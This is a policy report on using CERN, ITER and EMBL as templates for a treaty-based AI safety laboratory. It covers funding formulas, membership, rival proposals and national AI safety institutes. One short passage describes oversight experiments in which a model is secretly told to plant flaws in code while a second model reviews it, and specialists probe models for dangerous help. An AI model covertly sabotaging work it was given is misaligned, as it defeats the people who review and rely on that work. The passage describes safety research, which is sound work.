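# CERN, ITER and EMBL as models for an international AI safety laboratory

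## How CERN, ITER and EMBL work, and why they are proposed as models for AI safety

CERN, ITER and EMBL are research organisations that governments set up by treaty and fund jointly. CERN, near Geneva, does particle physics. ITER, in southern France, is building an experimental fusion reactor. EMBL, which has its headquarters in Heidelberg, does molecular biology. Each body's member states send delegates to a council, which sets policy and approves the budget. For some years researchers and politicians have called for a similar body for artificial intelligence, often called a "CERN for AI", and some of them want it to work on safety in particular. Governments would set up this safety laboratory by treaty and fund its research on making AI systems safe.

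### The three organisations

Twelve European states signed the treaty founding CERN, the oldest of the three organisations, in July 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. The treaty, *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), commits members to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and rules out work for military requirements. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members and eleven associate members, including Brazil, India and Ukraine. Associate members have limited rights and pay a reduced contribution. Full members owe a total of 1,232 million Swiss francs for 2026, and Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy account for 58 per cent of that, based on the figures in CERN's *Member States' Contributions*. Much of the money goes into accelerators, which collide particles at very high speeds so that physicists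 can study the results. CERN's Large Hadron Collider is the largest and most powerful accelerator in the world (Prešerene, 2025, *Slovenia becomes a full member of CERN*). More than 600 institutes and universities use CERN's facilities. CERN pays only part of the cost of the experiments on its accelerators, and research agencies in member and non-member states cover the rest.

ITER exists to build and run one machine, a tokamak, which is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnets hold a gas so hot that atomic nuclei fuse, as they do in the Sun. The ITER Organization says the goal is fusion power at the scale of a power plant. Seven members signed the treaty in November 2006: China, the European Union (through Euratom, its atomic energy community), India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. All seven still belong. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September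 that Russia has kept its role despite European sanctions. According to the ITER Organization's *ITER Members*, Europe bears a little over 45 per cent of the construction cost and each of the other six about 9 per cent. The ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) records €386 million in cash from the members that year and another €216 million in equipment and other deliveries. Construction began in 2010, and the reactor has not yet run.

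Ten states founded EMBL, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, in 1974. FCT's *EMBL*, a page by Portugal's science funding agency, traces the idea to prominent scientists who wanted a counterpart to CERN because the United States then dominated molecular biology. EMBL counts Latvia, which joined in 2023, as its 29th full member, and EMBL's *Member states* also lists Australia as an associate. Its income in 2025 was €373.6 million, according to EMBL's *Annual Report 2025*. EMBL mainly provides shared services at six sites, rather than a single shared machine. Its institute near Cambridge maintains public databases of genes and proteins, while the Hamburg and Grenoble sites are beside large X-ray and neutron sources that biologists use to work out the shapes of molecules. Research took 32 per cent of spending in 2025, scientific services 27 per cent and training 8 per cent.

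Suppose Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set up an AI safety laboratory with a budget of 1 billion dollars a year. All eight have dealt with at least one of CERN, ITER and EMBL, but only France, Germany and Italy take part in all three.

| State | CERN | ITER | EMBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Member | Through the EU; host state | Member |
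| Germany | Member | Through the EU | Member; headquarters |
| Italy | Member | Through the EU | Member |
| United Kingdom | Member | Left after Brexit | Member |
| Japan | Observer | Member | Not a member |
| South Korea | Co-operation agreement | Member | Not a member |
| United States | Observer | Member | Not a member |
| Canada | Co-operation agreement | Technical co-operation agreement | Not a member |

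### How states pay

An assessed contribution is a payment that a member state owes under a treaty, with the amount fixed by an agreed rule. CERN and EMBL calculate it mainly from national income, and the resulting table of percentages is called the scale of contributions. Because the payment is a debt, the CERN Council (2026) had to pass a formal waiver when Ukraine asked for relief from its 2026 payment to CERN, about 1 million francs. The member states then raised their own payments to cover the gap.

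With a voluntary contribution, the giver decides the size and the timing. EMBL runs on a mixture of regular and voluntary contributions. Member states' regular contributions made up 44 per cent of its income in 2025, and special contributions, including extra British money for the databases near Cambridge, added 3 per cent. EMBL writes that member states provide the majority of its funding, but these two shares add up to 47 per cent. Competitive grants came to €72.7 million, of which the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, supplied 17 per cent. Germany promised a gift at the start, 12 million marks on top of the site, as Europhysics News (1973) reported when the founding states signed the treaty. Under the treaty, reprinted in EMBL's *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012), a gift from a member state is accepted unless two-thirds of the states voting find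 it inconsistent with the laboratory's purposes, whereas a private gift needs two-thirds in favour.

An in-kind contribution is equipment, staff or services that the laboratory credits at an agreed value. ITER relies on such contributions far more than CERN or EMBL does. Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?* explains that each member hires its own companies and research bodies to build parts of the reactor, then hands over the parts. Fusion for Energy is the agency that does this for Europe, and every other member has an equivalent.

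The ITER Organization and the member's agency first sign a contract that values a component in the ITER Unit of Account, an in-house currency. One unit equalled 1,000 US dollars in January 1989 and €2,082 in 2024. The agency buys the component from domestic manufacturers, and the ITER Organization credits the member as it confirms each milestone. Because the credit is based on the agreed value rather than the actual cost, the member should in principle cover any overrun. Europe bought its last section of the reactor's vacuum vessel this way from Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

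This arrangement shields the project from exchange-rate swings and gives each member's industry practice in building reactor parts. It also makes the total cost hard to know, since each member pays its own factories at its own prices. The ITER Organization once estimated construction at roughly €13 billion by scaling up Europe's estimate of its own share. The organisation describes nine-tenths of contributions as in kind, yet in 2024 cash contributions far exceeded deliveries. The credits also do not match the agreed shares. By the end of 2024 Japan had earned 19.8 per cent of all in-kind credits and the United States 6.1 per cent, although the two bear equal shares of the construction cost.

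### What a treaty adds to a grant

Governments can fund international research without a treaty. A ministry signs a grant agreement with a university or institute, usually for a few years. The recipient stays under the law of the country where it is based, its staff are ordinary employees there, and the money stops when the grant ends. A treaty instead creates a new body with different arrangements for legal status, staffing and funding.

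EMBL and ITER have legal personality, which means that they exist in law in their own right. EMBL can sign contracts, own and sell property and go to court. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives ITER these powers and also allows it to conclude agreements with states. The host state therefore does not own the laboratory.

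The organisation is immune from national courts and taxes to the extent that its members agree. Staff usually pay an internal tax to the organisation instead of national income tax, and at ITER this tax raised €36 million in 2024. ITER must still obey French law on safety and licensing, and its council can waive immunity by a unanimous vote.

CERN, ITER and EMBL all have international staff. Their treaties forbid employees to seek or accept instructions from any government, and governments must respect that independence. The rules on whom to hire vary more. Under ITER's treaty, the distribution of posts should take account of each member's contribution. At EMBL, about a third of the workforce in 2025 came from non-member countries.

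Members also take on obligations that run for many years. The ITER agreement has an initial term of 35 years. EMBL's founders committed for seven years, and its council still sets a minimum period of participation for each new programme and a spending limit for that period. Directors can rely on these commitments when they hire people and order equipment. The drawback is that treaties are hard to change, because every member state must accept any amendment to the CERN or EMBL text.

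### AI safety research, compute and frontier models

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, understandable, testable and hard to misuse. One branch, interpretability, studies what happens inside a model. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until its answers improve, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Interpretability researchers record the model's internal activity while it works, use a second program to split that activity into recognisable components, and then switch one component off. If the model's behaviour changes as they predicted, they have evidence that they understood that component.

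Another kind of project tests whether people can supervise AI systems that do long tasks on their own. Researchers give a model a programming job with a hidden instruction to plant a flaw in the code, ask a second model to review the work, and count how many flaws the reviewer catches and how often it raises a false alarm. To study misuse, biologists or computer-security specialists spend days trying to extract dangerous help from a model. Its developers then strengthen the safeguards, and the specialists try again.

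All of this needs compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them to train, run and study AI models. Much of it also needs frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Private companies train most frontier models, and a model can stop being one within months as better ones appear.

### Why states pool research money

The simplest reason for states to share a laboratory is that they want a machine that costs too much for one state. Suppose a machine costs 8 billion dollars and is worth 2 billion to each of eight states. None of them would build it alone, but if they split the bill equally, each pays 1 billion for something worth 2 billion. The group can also exclude states that don't pay, which gives a state that wants to use the machine a reason to join.

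The other reason concerns public goods. A public good is something that one country can use without leaving less for the rest, and from which nobody can easily be shut out, such as a published method for testing AI models. Each state would rather that others paid for it. Suppose the laboratory of eight is funded in equal shares, and every dollar it spends is worth 30 cents to each member. A state that pays its 125 million dollars gets 300 million in value, a net gain of 175 million. If it stops paying while the other seven carry on, the budget falls to 875 million, but the state still gets 262.5 million in value without paying anything. Every member has the same incentive to stop paying, but if they all do, the laboratory closes and each loses its 175 million gain. Economists call this problem free-riding. Assessed contributions are a remedy because each state commits to paying on the understanding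 that the others do too.

Cost mattered most at CERN. The physicist Lew Kowarski, who helped to found it, recalled in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) that around 1950 no single European nation seemed willing to pay for a leading place in high-energy physics. The United States was already building accelerators by itself, so whether a project is too costly for one state depends on the state and on how much it wants the result. CERN's findings are also a public good, since its convention requires it to publish them or make them generally available.

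ITER is the clearest case of countries sharing the cost of an expensive machine. Each member outside Europe pays about an eleventh of the construction cost and gets access to all the scientific results and intellectual property. Members keep some of the benefit to themselves, because the treaty allows time to protect inventions before ITER publishes. EMBL provides more of a public good, since biologists everywhere use its databases and the people it trains take their skills to other laboratories. Its treaty sets a looser test than cost, under which EMBL should concentrate on work "not normally or easily carried out in national institutions", though cost is also a reason for sharing the X-ray and neutron facilities.

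Politics also played a part in CERN's creation. Kowarski wrote that statesmen wanted visible signs of European unity at the same time as physicists wanted accelerators.

Advocates of an AI safety laboratory appeal to both economic reasons: compute at the frontier is expensive, and safety methods help every country that adopts them, whether or not it paid. To turn that argument into an institution, the eight states would have to decide:

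1. what the laboratory is for, and which work it leaves to others;
2. how much each state contributes, and in what form;
3. who may use the facilities, and how the members vote;
4. how to keep costs under control;
5. what happens when a member leaves, stops paying or has to go;
6. which results to publish when some of them could help an attacker;
7. how to keep up when equipment and methods date within a few years;
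8. how to obtain compute and models that private companies own.

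## Deciding what the laboratory is for

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in a 2017 New York Times article because he wanted faster progress. He thought that university groups were too small for the hardest problems in AI and that companies had little reason to share their results. He has since argued that the same kind of laboratory could take safety research further than any one company or country can, as Elliot Jones noted in an essay for the policy institute Chatham House.

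Others have used the CERN name or model for quite different projects. Stix (2021), in a survey of European AI policy, listed a CERN for AI among three proposals for a European AI laboratory. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposed a multilateral institute with a laboratory at an established university. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, Koukoulopoulos's *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026) called for researchers to build a common institution for mathematics and science.

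Most of the proposals that matter to the eight states aim to do safety research, to have governments and companies build frontier models together, or to help Europe catch up with the United States and China. The choice of purpose largely determines how much the states would pay and how much their researchers could publish.

### A laboratory for safety research

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions that governments might create: a commission of experts, a body that sets and perhaps monitors standards, a body that spreads access to AI, and an "AI Safety Project". Only the AI Safety Project is modelled on CERN and ITER. It would have a large amount of compute, its own engineers, and access to companies' models by agreement. Leading safety researchers would study frontier models there but would not build them.

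Ho and colleagues argued for shared funding because safety is a public good, but they did not say how the members should divide the cost. They expected the US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project, because these groups took the risks most seriously. They wanted a broad membership later so that developers around the world would act on the results. They also noted that the project need not be intergovernmental.

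The project would publish its safety findings for anyone to use. Members might jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply to one another, which would give states a reason to join. Findings that could help an attacker need separate rules.

In 2023, Ho and colleagues drew up a table of what international bodies were doing about AI, and it had no entry for safety research. They mentioned two efforts that might fill the gap, a British taskforce and the American plan for a multilateral institute, and described both as exploratory. The taskforce has since become a national institute, and ten governments have formed a network of such bodies. Companies have also begun to pool some work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum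 runs a fund for independent safety research. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of a trial in which each tested the other's models. A new laboratory would have to offer something these arrangements don't.

### A joint project to build frontier models

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has a bigger project in mind. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in building larger models if all the other companies agreed to one, and he said he thought so. He then described an "international CERN equivalent for AI", where the best researchers would take the final steps towards artificial general intelligence together, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. He defines artificial general intelligence as a system with the full range of human mental abilities.

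*Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces these remarks from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Wright thought they were easy to make, since nobody expects the other companies to agree soon. Hassabis conceded part of the point, saying that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the rest of the world joined in.

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI and was one of the co-authors of the 2023 paper, has written a much more detailed version. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposed that a small but growing coalition of companies and countries take four steps, which would overlap in practice:

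1. design chips and data centres that are extremely hard to steal from or tamper with;
2. pool safety research, and agree on a plan for making AI more capable;
3. build AI well beyond human level, with safety tests along the way;
4. distribute the benefits around the world, partly through weaker versions of the strongest model.

He put security first because thieves could otherwise steal whatever the coalition built. His main argument for merging the work is that a project far ahead of everyone else could slow down when it found a safety problem without being overtaken, which companies in a close race cannot do.

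In Brundage's proposal, governments and companies would both pay for the laboratory. They would publish some scientific findings and release some products, but keep the weights of the strongest models (the numbers that make a model work) secret. Brundage left open who could sell what.

Others would add controls on everyone outside the project. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) pairs a single facility for training frontier models with an inspection agency, and only countries that made verifiable safety commitments could import large numbers of chips. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* describes MAGIC, a joint laboratory that would release its breakthroughs only after its researchers had shown they were safe. A worldwide ban would stop anyone else from training models above a set amount of compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for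 AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a milder version, a partnership between companies and allied governments under American leadership.

The "Frontier AI Collaborative" proposed by Ho and colleagues is often a poor fit for this group. They modelled it mainly on Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries. The Collaborative could develop models itself, or buy access from companies and pass it on to countries that the market serves badly. Member states and development programmes would pay. More speculatively, governments could offer membership as a reward to states that accept limits on their own AI work. Ho and colleagues doubted that anyone could spread access to the most powerful systems without also spreading the danger.

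Joint development poses two problems for the eight states. The first is membership. According to the Chatham House essay, most leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and China isn't one of the eight. Unless China agreed to stop and the American companies agreed to merge their work, the eight would only add another competitor. CERN did not have this problem because no company was competing with it to find the Higgs boson.

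The other problem is money. One European plan for building frontier models would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over three years, more than ten times what the eight would spend. Brundage also warned that a badly designed project could concentrate power. He would keep the technology in one place but spread the decisions widely, and he cited CERN as a precedent. But CERN's council never had to decide who could use a technology with military value on this scale.

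### A European laboratory

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in 2024 to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, turned the idea into a plan in *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. They proposed a European laboratory that would build its own frontier models, with one site for researchers and one to five for computing. European governments would supply most of the money, and screened companies could also contribute. The laboratory would publish openly where that was responsible, and firms could build products on its research.

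The follow-up, CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, proposes that the EU create the body as a joint undertaking with several tiers of membership. EU law already allows this kind of partnership, so the body would not need a treaty like CERN's.

The computer scientists Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens also want a single centre, with the stated aim of technological sovereignty. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 they argued that spreading computing money across Europe was not enough and warned governments against diluting the CERN idea.

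These plans include trustworthy AI, and Juijn and colleagues made it the core mission. But the laboratory would also be meant to help European firms compete, and five of the eight states are outside the EU. American taxpayers, for example, have little reason to fund a rival to American companies. The eight would therefore do best to start from the safety laboratory, and most of the objections below apply to that proposal.

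### Objections to a safety laboratory

Particle physicists share a laboratory because they all need the same enormous machine, which safety researchers mostly don't. The Chatham House essay suggests that the field may need "more dynamic, distributed initiatives", and small teams do much of the work, running experiments that other teams can repeat. With 1 billion dollars a year, the eight states could fund 500 projects at 2 million dollars each through their existing research agencies. They would need no treaty or building, and a failed project would cost them little.

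This objection is strong against a copy of CERN but weaker against a laboratory like EMBL, whose shared databases and instruments are useful without a giant machine. Some safety work is also growing in scale. Brundage wants large numbers of AI systems to do safety research under human supervision, which takes a lot of compute.

The other reply is about access to models. Brundage points out that interpretability researchers either work inside a company or study openly available models that are somewhat behind the best. A secure site could let outsiders examine the strongest models without their owners having to release them publicly, and the 2-million-dollar grants cannot buy that access. Not all the work should move to the site, though, and the eight could keep a good part of the budget for outside groups.

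Committing to chips is also less risky than committing to an accelerator, because the states can buy chips in batches and stop, whereas a half-built accelerator is worthless.

Some people who worry a great deal about AI call the idea a distraction. They think governments lack enforcement and political will far more than they lack research, so a new laboratory would not change companies' incentives. In their view, merging the leading companies during a pause might make the world much safer, but the companies won't agree to it. Politicians might fund a new public laboratory that tries to catch up with the companies, but the critics think that would do little for safety.

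These critics want governments to agree first on red lines, things that no developer may do. An inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, would follow. Governments followed this order to protect the ozone layer, agreeing on the goal in general terms in 1985 and setting limits on particular chemicals two years later.

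The point about catching up does not apply to a laboratory that never tries to build the strongest model. Inspectors also need something to measure. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and test how enriched it is, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon, so a red line against such models would be hard to enforce. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier would put research first, and he criticises a plan by US senators for concentrating on rules that support innovation and neglecting investment in research on AI's risks.

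The laboratory's purpose also affects which states must join. An inspection regime would need both the United States and China, and Ho and colleagues observe that states find it harder to agree on monitoring the more intrusive it is. Eight friendly states could open a laboratory without waiting for agreement on inspections.

Even so, the critics may be right that research is not the bottleneck. If companies already know how to make their models safer and choose not to, more research will not change their minds, and ministers have limited time for AI treaties. Hassabis himself has lately put his effort into oversight. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports his proposal for a US-led standards body, modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers, that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down. By August he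 had stepped back from the daily running of Google DeepMind and was discussing the proposal with the heads of other AI companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026). A standards body and a laboratory would do different jobs, and the standards body could use the laboratory's tests. Governments that can manage only one should probably choose the standards body, because it would have powers over companies.

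Brundage's own complaint is that the idea has a low "policy readiness level". Supporters have not produced a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and governments. He lists what they have left open, including:

- the goals, and which countries take part;
- why a company or a country would join;
- the legal form, and who makes the decisions;
- whether to start afresh or build on private companies;
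- who profits from the results.

He also accepts that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He thinks it should avoid work that private firms do better, such as designing chips, and that its founders should discuss in advance how to wind it down.

Brundage was writing about a joint project to build the most powerful AI in the world, and a safety laboratory leaves far less to settle. Nobody has to merge companies or agree on a plan for superhuman AI, and the treaties of CERN and EMBL already contain tested rules on legal status, staff and voting. The main gap is access to models, because a treaty binds only the states that sign it. The eight would still have to negotiate with the companies or pass laws at home.

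The last objection, raised by Ho and colleagues, is that an AI Safety Project could draw safety researchers out of the companies that build frontier models. Researchers may do their best work close to the engineers, where they can see how a system is made, and a company with a weaker safety team is more dangerous. The Chatham House essay adds that a public laboratory without the newest models might struggle to attract good people.

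Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, which would let researchers work at the laboratory while keeping a post at a company. They also expect the project's reputation and equipment to enlarge the field by attracting scientists who would not otherwise work on safety. Companies may find CERN's version of dual appointments easier to accept. Most physicists who use CERN keep their university jobs and visit to use its machine. If the eight offered visiting posts of a year or two and recruited permanent staff mainly from universities, the companies would lose fewer people. Visitors from companies would still have a conflict of interest, because they might be reluctant to publish bad news about their employers' models.

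### The network of national institutes

The eight states already have a cheaper arrangement. Britain and the United States announced national AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical government bodies with no power to regulate. They mainly evaluate models, testing, for example, how much help a model gives with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. They also develop standards and co-operate with other countries. The EU's AI Office does similar tests but also has regulatory powers.

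Governments then linked the institutes in an international network. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the eight states are members themselves, and Germany and Italy take part through the EU.

The network and some of its members have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

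Araujo and colleagues collected the funding that governments had announced by autumn 2024:

| Jurisdiction | Body at the time | Announced funding |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | £100 million until 2030 |
| European Union | AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | C$50 million |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set it up, in 2022 |
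| United States | AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024–25 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Unclear |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Unclear |

The five known sums total about 260 million dollars at the exchange rates of the time, and the British money was meant to last for years. The eight-member laboratory would spend nearly four times that total in a single year.

Members of the network jointly tested AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and published the exercise in July 2025. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led those on cyber-attacks. Much of the value came from comparing methods, since two institutes can get different results from the same model if they set up the test differently.

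This arrangement lets an institute start work without waiting for eight parliaments to ratify a treaty, and use its own country's secret information about weapons and hackers. But the network has no common budget, laboratory or staff. Each government spends its own money on its own priorities and can change them quickly, as the new names suggest. No rule obliges a member to pay for work that mostly benefits the others, so the free-riding problem remains.

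Outside the EU, the institutes also depend largely on companies' goodwill for access to models. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that this closeness to industry could affect the institutes' impartiality. A treaty laboratory might be more independent of any one government, but it would still need the same companies to co-operate.

### Which tasks need pooling

The eight states can judge each research task separately. Four questions cover most cases:

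1. Would one state pay for this by itself?
2. If not, is the work too expensive for one state, or is each state hoping that another will pay?
3. Do the researchers need to share equipment, staff or access in one place?
4. Would working together cost more in delay or lost secrecy than it gains?

Suppose a study costs 2 million dollars and is worth 3 million to Canada alone. Canada will pay for it, and if Canada publishes the results everyone else can read them. Sending the proposal through a council of eight would only add delay.

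Now suppose that the same study is worth 1 million dollars to each of the eight states. No state will pay for it alone, even though it is worth 8 million to the group. The states should share the cost, but they still don't need a laboratory, because they can put money into a common fund and give a university a grant. Only the third question separates a fund from a laboratory. *Building Big Science from the Bottom Up* makes a related distinction between projects that governments start to reach a goal of their own and those, such as particle accelerators, that scientists start because the cost is too large for any one group.

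| Research task | Share the cost? | Common laboratory? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability on small, openly available models | Yes | No | Small teams can do it with modest compute |
| Interpretability on large models that companies keep private | Yes | Yes | Researchers need the model's weights, under guard |
| Developing tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | A small team | Researchers can mostly use the models remotely |
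| Testing a particular model just before release | No | No | Speed matters, and some tests use national secrets |
| Large, repeated trials of how well people can supervise AI agents | Yes | Yes | They need a lot of compute, and every country can use the results |
| Harm in a particular use, such as hiring or medicine | Rarely | No | The harm may appear only in use, where national regulators can see it |

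The entries on interpretability and tests follow Ho and colleagues, who classify research by the access to models it needs. Remote access is enough for developing many tests. Interpretability research needs the weights, but often not those of the newest model, which companies guard most closely. Private-model interpretability is therefore a good first task for the laboratory, because the eight could ask for last year's models and leave the hardest negotiation, over the newest ones, until later.

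Some of these answers will change, because a trial that needs a national budget today may cost a university very little in three years. The states could therefore write the questions into the treaty, as EMBL's founders did with a looser test, and let the council apply them to each new programme. If the treaty listed research topics instead, every member would have to agree before the laboratory could drop one.

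## Setting each country's contribution

Members of CERN and EMBL pay in proportion to their national income, while ITER's seven members negotiated fixed shares. CERN publishes its calculation in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, and the eight states could adopt its rule almost unchanged. The difficulty is that the American economy is larger than the other seven states' economies combined.

### CERN's formula

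Article VII of CERN's convention bases each member's share on its average net national income (NNI) at factor cost over the three latest years with available statistics. NNI is gross national income, everything a country's residents earn at home and abroad, minus the wear on buildings and machines. Measuring it at factor cost means subtracting indirect taxes, such as value-added tax, and adding subsidies. Without this adjustment, a country that taxes sales would look richer than an otherwise identical one that taxes wages, because sales taxes raise prices.

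The calculation has four steps:

1. Take each member's NNI for the three years, in its own currency.
2. Convert each year's figure into Swiss francs at that year's average exchange rate.
3. Average the three results.
4. Divide by the total for all the members.

The British figures in CERN's *Scale of Contributions 2018* (2017) work out like this:

| Year | British NNI (billion pounds) | Francs per pound | British NNI (billion francs) |
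|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,289 | 1.4496 | 1,868 |
| 2014 | 1,338 | 1.5065 | 2,016 |
| 2015 | 1,374 | 1.4705 | 2,020 |

Britain's average is 1,968 billion francs, out of a total of 12,423 billion for the 22 members at the time, so its share was 15.84 per cent. On CERN's scale for 2026, Britain's share is 15.07 per cent, or 186 million of the 1,232 million francs that members owe. Germany owes the most, 20.44 per cent or 252 million, and Estonia the least, 0.17 per cent or 2 million.

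Exchange rates affect each country's share. German income rose by 7 per cent in euros between 2013 and 2015 but fell by 7 per cent in francs, because the franc climbed sharply in 2015. The franc's rise would not have changed Germany's share if every member had used the euro, but the pound held its value against the franc, so Britain's share grew and the euro countries' shares fell.

For countries without usable NNI figures, CERN multiplies gross domestic product (GDP) by a common ratio of about 72 per cent. In 2018 it did this for Bulgaria, Cyprus, India, Pakistan, Romania, Serbia and Ukraine.

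The convention provides for a new scale every three years. In practice the Council now approves one each June for the following year, most recently the scale for 2027, according to CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026). The income data are therefore rather old by the time countries pay. The latest data used to calculate Britain's 2018 contribution were from 2015.

### The forecast that CERN gave up

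CERN used to deal with old data by forecasting. CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) gives the weights that it applied to each country's income in 2007, 2008 and 2009:

forecast = −7/6 × (2007 income) + 2/6 × (2008 income) + 11/6 × (2009 income)

The weights, which add up to one, come from the straight line that best fits the three years of income, extended to 2011, the budget year. The line's height in 2011 is the average of the three incomes plus three times the average yearly change, which gives weights of −7/6, 2/6 and 11/6. The aim was to base each country's contribution on its probable income in the year it paid.

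Switzerland's forecast illustrates the problem without any currency conversion. Switzerland earned 419 billion francs in 2007, 394 billion in 2008 and 446 billion in 2009, an average of 420 billion. Its income rose by an average of 13.4 billion a year from 2007 to 2009. The forecast added three times that increase, about 40 billion, to the average. The result was 460 billion, more than Switzerland had earned in any of the three years. Finland's income fell over the same period, and its forecast was lower than its income in any of the three years.

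The forecast also changed sharply from one year to the next. The low 2008 figure was the latest available for the 2010 scale, so it had a weight of 11/6 and pulled the Swiss forecast down. A year later its weight was only 2/6. Switzerland's share in CERN's scales rose from 2.41 per cent in 2010 to 3.79 per cent in 2011. On the 2010 budget, those shares would have been 27 million and 42 million francs.

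The euro's fall from 1.50 francs in early 2009 to 1.34 in the second half of 2010 also raised the Swiss share, because it made most other members look poorer beside Switzerland. Keeping the 2011 exchange rates but replacing the forecast with a plain average gives a Swiss share of about 3.45 per cent. The weights alone therefore added about a tenth to the Swiss bill for 2011.

The old method also made contributions hard for finance ministries to plan for, because it converted all three years of income at the average exchange rate of the latest four months. CERN's *Nouvelles modalités de calcul du barème des contributions des États membres* (2009) compared the scale already in force with one calculated half a year later from the same three years of income. Poland's income figures had barely changed, but its share dropped from 2.85 to 2.20 per cent because the zloty had lost 29 per cent against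 the franc.

Members doubted the forecast for years. In September 2001 the Finance Committee asked for a comparison with a simple average, according to the library record of CERN's *Effectiveness of the current method of calculating member states' contributions* (2002). In March 2009 the committee asked for simulations of other methods, aiming to keep the shares as steady as possible. The chosen method used a simple average and converted each year's income at that year's exchange rate. According to CERN's *Hundred and Fifty-Third Session of Council* (2009), the Council approved it that December for introduction no later than 2013. CERN still used the old weights for 2011. The Council approved the 2013 scale in June 2012, six months earlier in the year than it used to, which was one of the purposes of the change.

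The new method also has a drawback, which would have affected Britain most. For 2010 the old method gave Britain 13.82 per cent and the new one 17.17 per cent, about a quarter more. The gap came from exchange rates, since the old weights gave Britain the higher income in pounds. A pound bought 2.40 francs in 2007 and 1.66 in early 2009, so the plain average would have based Britain's contribution on a stronger pound than it now had. A formula that responds slowly protects a country from sudden rises in its bill, but it also delays relief when the country's currency collapses. Delaying the start until 2013 gave members time to prepare.

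Shares have since changed only slightly. According to CERN, Germany's fell from 21.13 per cent in 2024 to 20.44 per cent in 2026, and France's fell from 13.43 to 12.96 per cent. The plain average is the better choice for the eight states, whose currencies include the yen, the won and the pound, because governments plan their budgets several years ahead and value a predictable bill more than an up-to-date one.

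### Caps, discounts and entry payments

A formula based only on income can produce a bill that one state refuses to pay, so CERN's founders capped contributions. Under the original 1953 text, no member had to pay more than 25 per cent of the cost of the basic programme, or 30 per cent during a provisional period to the end of 1954. France and Britain started at 23.84 per cent each, just under the limit, and West Germany at 17.70 per cent. The cap did not apply to optional programmes, which only some members joined.

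Since it was amended in 1971, the convention has contained no fixed maximum percentage. The Council may set a maximum for any programme if two-thirds of all the members agree, and can then change it only if no state taking part in the programme votes against the change. The original 25 per cent maximum would not reduce any member's contribution today, because even Germany's share is well below it.

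The 1953 treaty could enter into force only when seven states, including Switzerland, had ratified it and those states accounted for at least 75 per cent of the contributions. The eight states would need to be careful in copying this rule. If the United States owed more than half of the budget, their treaty could not enter into force without it. If the American share were capped at 25 per cent, the other seven would reach exactly 75 per cent by themselves.

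The Council can lower a member's payment because of "special circumstances". The convention gives low income per head as an example and lets the Council set the threshold. None of the eight is poor enough for this to matter at the start, but it would matter if they later wanted members from Africa or South Asia.

Associate members pay much less than full members. CERN works out a theoretical share, the percentage that the country would pay as a full member, and charges a fraction of it. India's theoretical share for 2018 was 10.93 per cent, and India, Pakistan and Turkey each paid a tenth of their theoretical shares. On the 2026 scale India's payment is 18.9 million francs. If the 10 per cent rate still applies, full membership would cost India about 189 million, slightly more than Britain pays.

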